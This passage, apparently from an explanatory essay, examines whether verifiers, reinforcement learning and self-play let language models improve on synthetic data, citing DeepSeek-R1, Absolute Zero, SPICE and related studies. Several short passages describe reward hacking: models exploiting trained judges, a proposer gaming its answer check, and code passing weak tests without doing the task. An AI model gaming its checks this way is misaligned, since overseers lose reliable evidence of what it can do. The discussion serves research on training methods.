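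People are another source of variety. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. But writing with a model may reduce this variety. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with a model trained to follow instructions made people's texts more alike.

### Measuring what one model can learn from another

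A developer could test this with several thousand unpublished questions that have known answers. One model, the learner, would be paired in turn with more samples from itself, copies with different personas, copies trained on separate text, copies with different tools, and models from other companies. All the partners should be about as accurate as the learner, except where tools give them an advantage, because learning from a stronger model would be distillation. Each set of partners would give the same number of answers to every question, at the same total cost.

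For each set, the developer would measure how often the learner is wrong while most of its partners agree on the right answer, and subtract how often the learner is right while most of them agree on a wrong one. For the three independent models at the start of this section, the result was 8.4 percentage points. The result for the learner's own samples is the baseline, since a developer can get that gain without any other model.

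The developer would then train the learner on each set's majority answers, without revealing the correct ones, and train the partners on the exchanges too. After each of perhaps five rounds, it would repeat the count on new questions. If models from other companies beat the learner's own samples by several points and still did so in the fifth round, current models would differ enough to keep teaching one another. If the advantage were large in the first round and gone by the third, the models would need new separate data or tools to keep doing so. If the advantage never appeared, the developer would do better to draw more samples from one model.

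## Whether checking machine output can take the place of new human text

Unlike a majority vote, a verifier can correct a mistake that most of the voters share, if it is better at judging answers than the model is at writing them. Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of questions correctly, and a verifier passes 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 270 right ones and 70 wrong ones pass, so about 79 per cent of the filtered answers are right. A developer can train the next model on them.

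The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after filtering = odds before × (pass rate of right answers / pass rate of wrong answers)

Here the verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, from 3:7 to 27:7. If the questions get harder, the factor stays the same but the starting odds fall. If the model is right only 1 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of the answers that pass are right, so a developer who trains on them is training mostly on mistakes.

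A second round helps only if the verifier's mistakes are random. In that case, a model that is right 79 per cent of the time produces answers that are 97 per cent right after filtering. But if the 70 wrong answers passed because the verifier always accepts one kind of mistake, they will pass every round, while a tenth of the right answers are lost each time. If each new model reproduces the mixture it trained on, accuracy falls from 79 per cent after the first round to 78 after the second, 60 after the tenth and 34 after the twentieth.

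### What a biased verifier does in the long run

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a similar result for linear regression, the simple kind of model that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used to study accumulation. In each round, the current model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains only on what passed. The verifier accepts an item if it lies close enough to what a certain set of weights, θ_c, would predict. It never reveals those weights. If θ_k stands for the weights of the model after k rounds, then

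E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + noise

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The noise disappears as the amount of accepted data per round grows. The models therefore approach θ_c, whether or not θ_c is correct.

For example, suppose the true value of a single weight is 10, the first model estimates it at 6, and the verifier's value is 11. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's value, the next estimates are 8.5, 9.75 and 10.375, and later ones approach 11. The error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. Stopping after the second round would give the best model, but even the final model is better than the first. If the verifier's value were 15, the first round would still help, bringing the estimate to 10.5, but the error would eventually rise to 5, more than the original 4.

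Models can keep improving only if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier brings them to the same end point sooner. The verifier's verdicts are the only outside information in the process, so without them, more synthetic data can limit the damage but can't bring a model closer to the truth.

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. Their verifier, a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the most realistic tenth of the output in each of 40 rounds. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of error, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 (lower is better). The verifier had passed on much, but not all, of what it had learned from the real images. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.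 The researchers suspect that the verifier also rejected too many unusual digits, which would mean that filtering can speed up the loss of rare content.

Their test on language is less informative. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, to summarize news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept for training the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The scores rose and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. But this verifier used human-written summaries as its reference, so the test doesn't show how a biased verifier would affect a language model. The theory also assumes that one correct set of weights exists, which may not be true of language.

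### Rewarding answers that match a known solution

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also relies on a verifier, but it uses the rejected answers too, by making the model less likely to produce them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-documented large example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual training on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A simple program compared the final result of a math problem with the known solution, or ran code against prepared tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

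Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score. Nobody had shown the model how to reason, yet it began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternatives. Part of the rise in accuracy came suddenly after about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length.

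This training needed very little new text. Each step used 32 questions, and the run made 1.6 passes over the collection, which implies that the collection held about 208,000 questions. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers to them. If each verdict was either right or wrong, the verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte, about the size of a novel saved as plain text. That is far too little to teach a model much about the world, so the gain must have come mostly from better use of what the model had learned in pretraining and whatever it worked out itself.

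People had to write the questions and supply the solutions or tests, however, so this method replaces human explanations but still depends on human problems. The resulting model also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and was weaker at writing and answering general questions. To fix these faults, the developers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several further training stages, which produced DeepSeek-R1.

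### Whether the training adds abilities

Such training may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. To distinguish these possibilities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem before and after training. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, a measure known as pass@k.

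Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how many attempts the measure allows. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before this training, solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After training, it solves A in 80 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 5.5 to 40 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

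Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The number of problems a model could solve in 256 attempts fell as training went on.

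Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The researchers conclude that the base model could already produce the solutions that the trained models find, which fits the account of self-training as sharpening. But in distillation, a student model could learn ways of reasoning from its teacher that the student had not shown before.

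The claim concerns current methods, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might go further. One of the programming models they tested had trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base with a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard.

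The order in which a model practises problems could matter. Suppose a hard problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so a group of 16 answers would almost never include a right one for the model to learn from. The same model solves a five-step problem once in 32 attempts, and about 40 per cent of groups include a right answer. If practice on five-step problems raises its accuracy to 90 per cent a step, and that carries over to longer problems, it will solve the 20-step problem 12 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that the base model would almost certainly have failed to solve in 1,000 attempts.

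Greater reliability can therefore become a new ability when a task is long enough. Reliability also matters in ordinary use, because 128 attempts are of little use to someone who can't tell which is right. The finding is more of a problem for a developer who hopes to repeat the process indefinitely. If each round narrows the range of problems a model can solve, later rounds have fewer successes to learn from.

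### Self-play with a program interpreter

A model can do without human-written problems if something outside it can work out the answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs. One model both sets and solves the problems. To set a problem, it writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.

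The interpreter rejects programs that fail to run or that give different outputs when run twice. The model gets no reward for proposing a problem that it always or never solves, which discourages problems that are too easy or impossible. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so it is highest for problems the model only occasionally solves.

Training started from just one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model already specialized for programming, from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent on tests of programming and mathematics. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although the training used only programs. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. It rose by only 3.2 points for the weaker Llama3.1-8B, so the method seems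 to depend on the model's existing ability.

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that their model's score of 50.4 per cent is higher than those of models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Much of that lead comes from starting with the programming model. When they started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 46.8 per cent. Another group trained the same model on 57,000 mathematical problems and scored 48.6. Coming within two points of that without any human problems is still impressive. As with Kuba and colleagues' "data-free" training, "zero data" refers only to the self-play stage.

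The experiment did not include a run without the interpreter, so it can't show how much the outside check contributed. Training the model only to solve problems, and not to set them, lowered the score from 46.8 to 45.4 per cent.

### Self-play with human documents

An interpreter can check what a program does, but it can't check facts such as who wrote an opera. Two later systems use documents to check such facts, so they combine interaction between AI roles with the human corpus. The experiments on both systems also test a version without part of the outside support.

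In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. A proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches Wikipedia for facts about it and writes a question that has that answer. A solver then searches for the answer. The solver earns a reward when it answers correctly, and the proposer earns one when the solver gets the question wrong.

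The proposer could win this game by writing questions whose stated answers are wrong, so a question counts only if the model answers it correctly when shown the proposer's documents. A proposer could still get around this check by reading five biographies and asking "Who was born first?", which is easy to answer from those pages and impossible without them. The researchers prevent this by mixing in unrelated documents.

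The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions rose from 41.5 to 49.5 per cent with the check, but only to about 42.2 without it. The effect was clearest on simple factual questions, where every version with the check scored at least 57.8 per cent and the version without it scored 49.5. On questions that require several linked facts, the result depended on the number of unrelated documents. The model scored best with four, but with seven it did slightly worse than without the check.

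The interaction between proposer and solver also mattered. When the researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the solver, the average reached 44.2 per cent. The solver soon answered about 90 per cent of the proposer's questions, and its scores on two outside tests rose and then fell. Combining the document check with a changing proposer worked much better than either alone. Lu and colleagues describe the method as needing no supervision, but the target answers came from public training sets, so people had already chosen what was worth asking about.

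*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) generates problems from documents. In one role, a model reads a passage and writes a question with an answer drawn from it. In the other, it has to answer without seeing the passage. The question writer gets the highest reward when half of the eight attempts to answer are correct. Given a passage on the solar system, an early version of the question writer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later version invented a planet with perfect eclipses and asked how far away its star must be, which requires a calculation with ratios.

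The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 tests rose from 35.8 to 44.9 per cent. In the comparison that isolated the effect of the documents, the model scored 43.9 per cent with them and 40.7 without. The documents account for a little under half of the gain, much less than the check did in *Search Self-play*. One likely reason is that the tests are different. A model can practise mathematics without reading anything, but it can't learn facts about real people by making them up.

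The choice of documents affected what the model learned. Training on mathematical documents alone gave an average of 53.4 per cent on the mathematics tests and 29.8 on the general ones, while general documents gave 44.4 and 37.0. The gain does not appear to come from distillation, because having a fixed model with 32 billion parameters write the questions raised the score only to 43.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues also report that R-Zero, in which a challenger and a solver work without outside answers, began to decline after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of its own labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

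These are the most encouraging results for combining interacting AI systems with human text, and they required surprisingly little human text. The whole *SPICE* run used 20,000 documents, each about four times. But the models were small, and nobody has shown that the gains continue once the documents become familiar. The answer keys may also contain errors, because the model wrote them.

### Problems that nobody has solved

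DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward compares an answer with a known solution, so it cannot be used on open problems in mathematics. A proof checker needs no known solution and can be used on such problems. Mathematics is therefore the field where checked machine output could most clearly go beyond the human corpus. A proof that passes is also reliable training text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

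Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A careless translation might say only that such a pair exists, and the checker would accept 3 and 5 as a proof. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the same weakness in systems that check their work by running code, where misjudged answers are less of a problem and the main cause of failure is a mismatch between the task and what the code tests. For instance, if the tests for a sorting program check only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

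If a proof isn't formal, people have to check it, and a long one can take specialists months to read. When a model produces proofs faster than specialists can read them, checking limits progress more than writing does. A proof checker also can't identify which theorems are worth proving, so it doesn't solve Noam Brown's problem of choosing a goal.

### Fields without a cheap check

In most subjects the verifier is another model or a person with limited time. Suppose the verifier in the opening example still passes 90 per cent of right answers but also passes 60 per cent of wrong ones, because they sound convincing. The share of right answers then rises only from 30 per cent before checking to 39 per cent among those that pass. Training also rewards the model for producing wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which researchers call reward hacking.

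DeepSeek's developers refused to use a trained judge for mathematics and programming because they had seen models exploit such judges in long training runs. For general helpfulness they had no alternative, so they trained a judge on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. They used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that more steps could lead to reward hacking. A weak verifier like this is still useful, but for far less training than R1-Zero's on mathematics, which had run for 10,400 steps.

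*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar difference in Gemma 4B, a small model that learned by writing and judging its own answers. Training on logic puzzles with definite answers improved its performance on such puzzles by about 10 per cent. Training on open-ended prompts improved its performance on two mathematics tests by only 1.6 and 2.9 per cent, probably because the model could not recognize flawed reasoning in its open-ended answers. But the prompts and tests also differed, and the researchers could not separate the causes.

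Some methods for open-ended subjects have no verifier. According to *G-Zero* (2026), an early approach rewards a model when its reasoning makes a reference answer more probable. That may work in law or history, where a good answer can take many forms. But someone has to provide the reference answers, so human text takes the place of a verifier, as it does in *SPICE*.

Checking machine output against existing text can't confirm facts that nobody has recorded yet, such as how patients respond to a new drug. For those facts, checking can't replace new human text or measurements that serve the same purpose.

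Checking machine output can still reduce the number of experiments needed to obtain that new evidence. Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 proposed drugs would work, and a cheap screening program passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad. It leaves 108 candidates, nine of which work. Because most of the candidates would fail, the screened list would make poor training text. But a laboratory could find the nine working drugs with about a ninth of the experiments needed to test all 1,000, and the results, including the 99 failures, would be new information for the next model.
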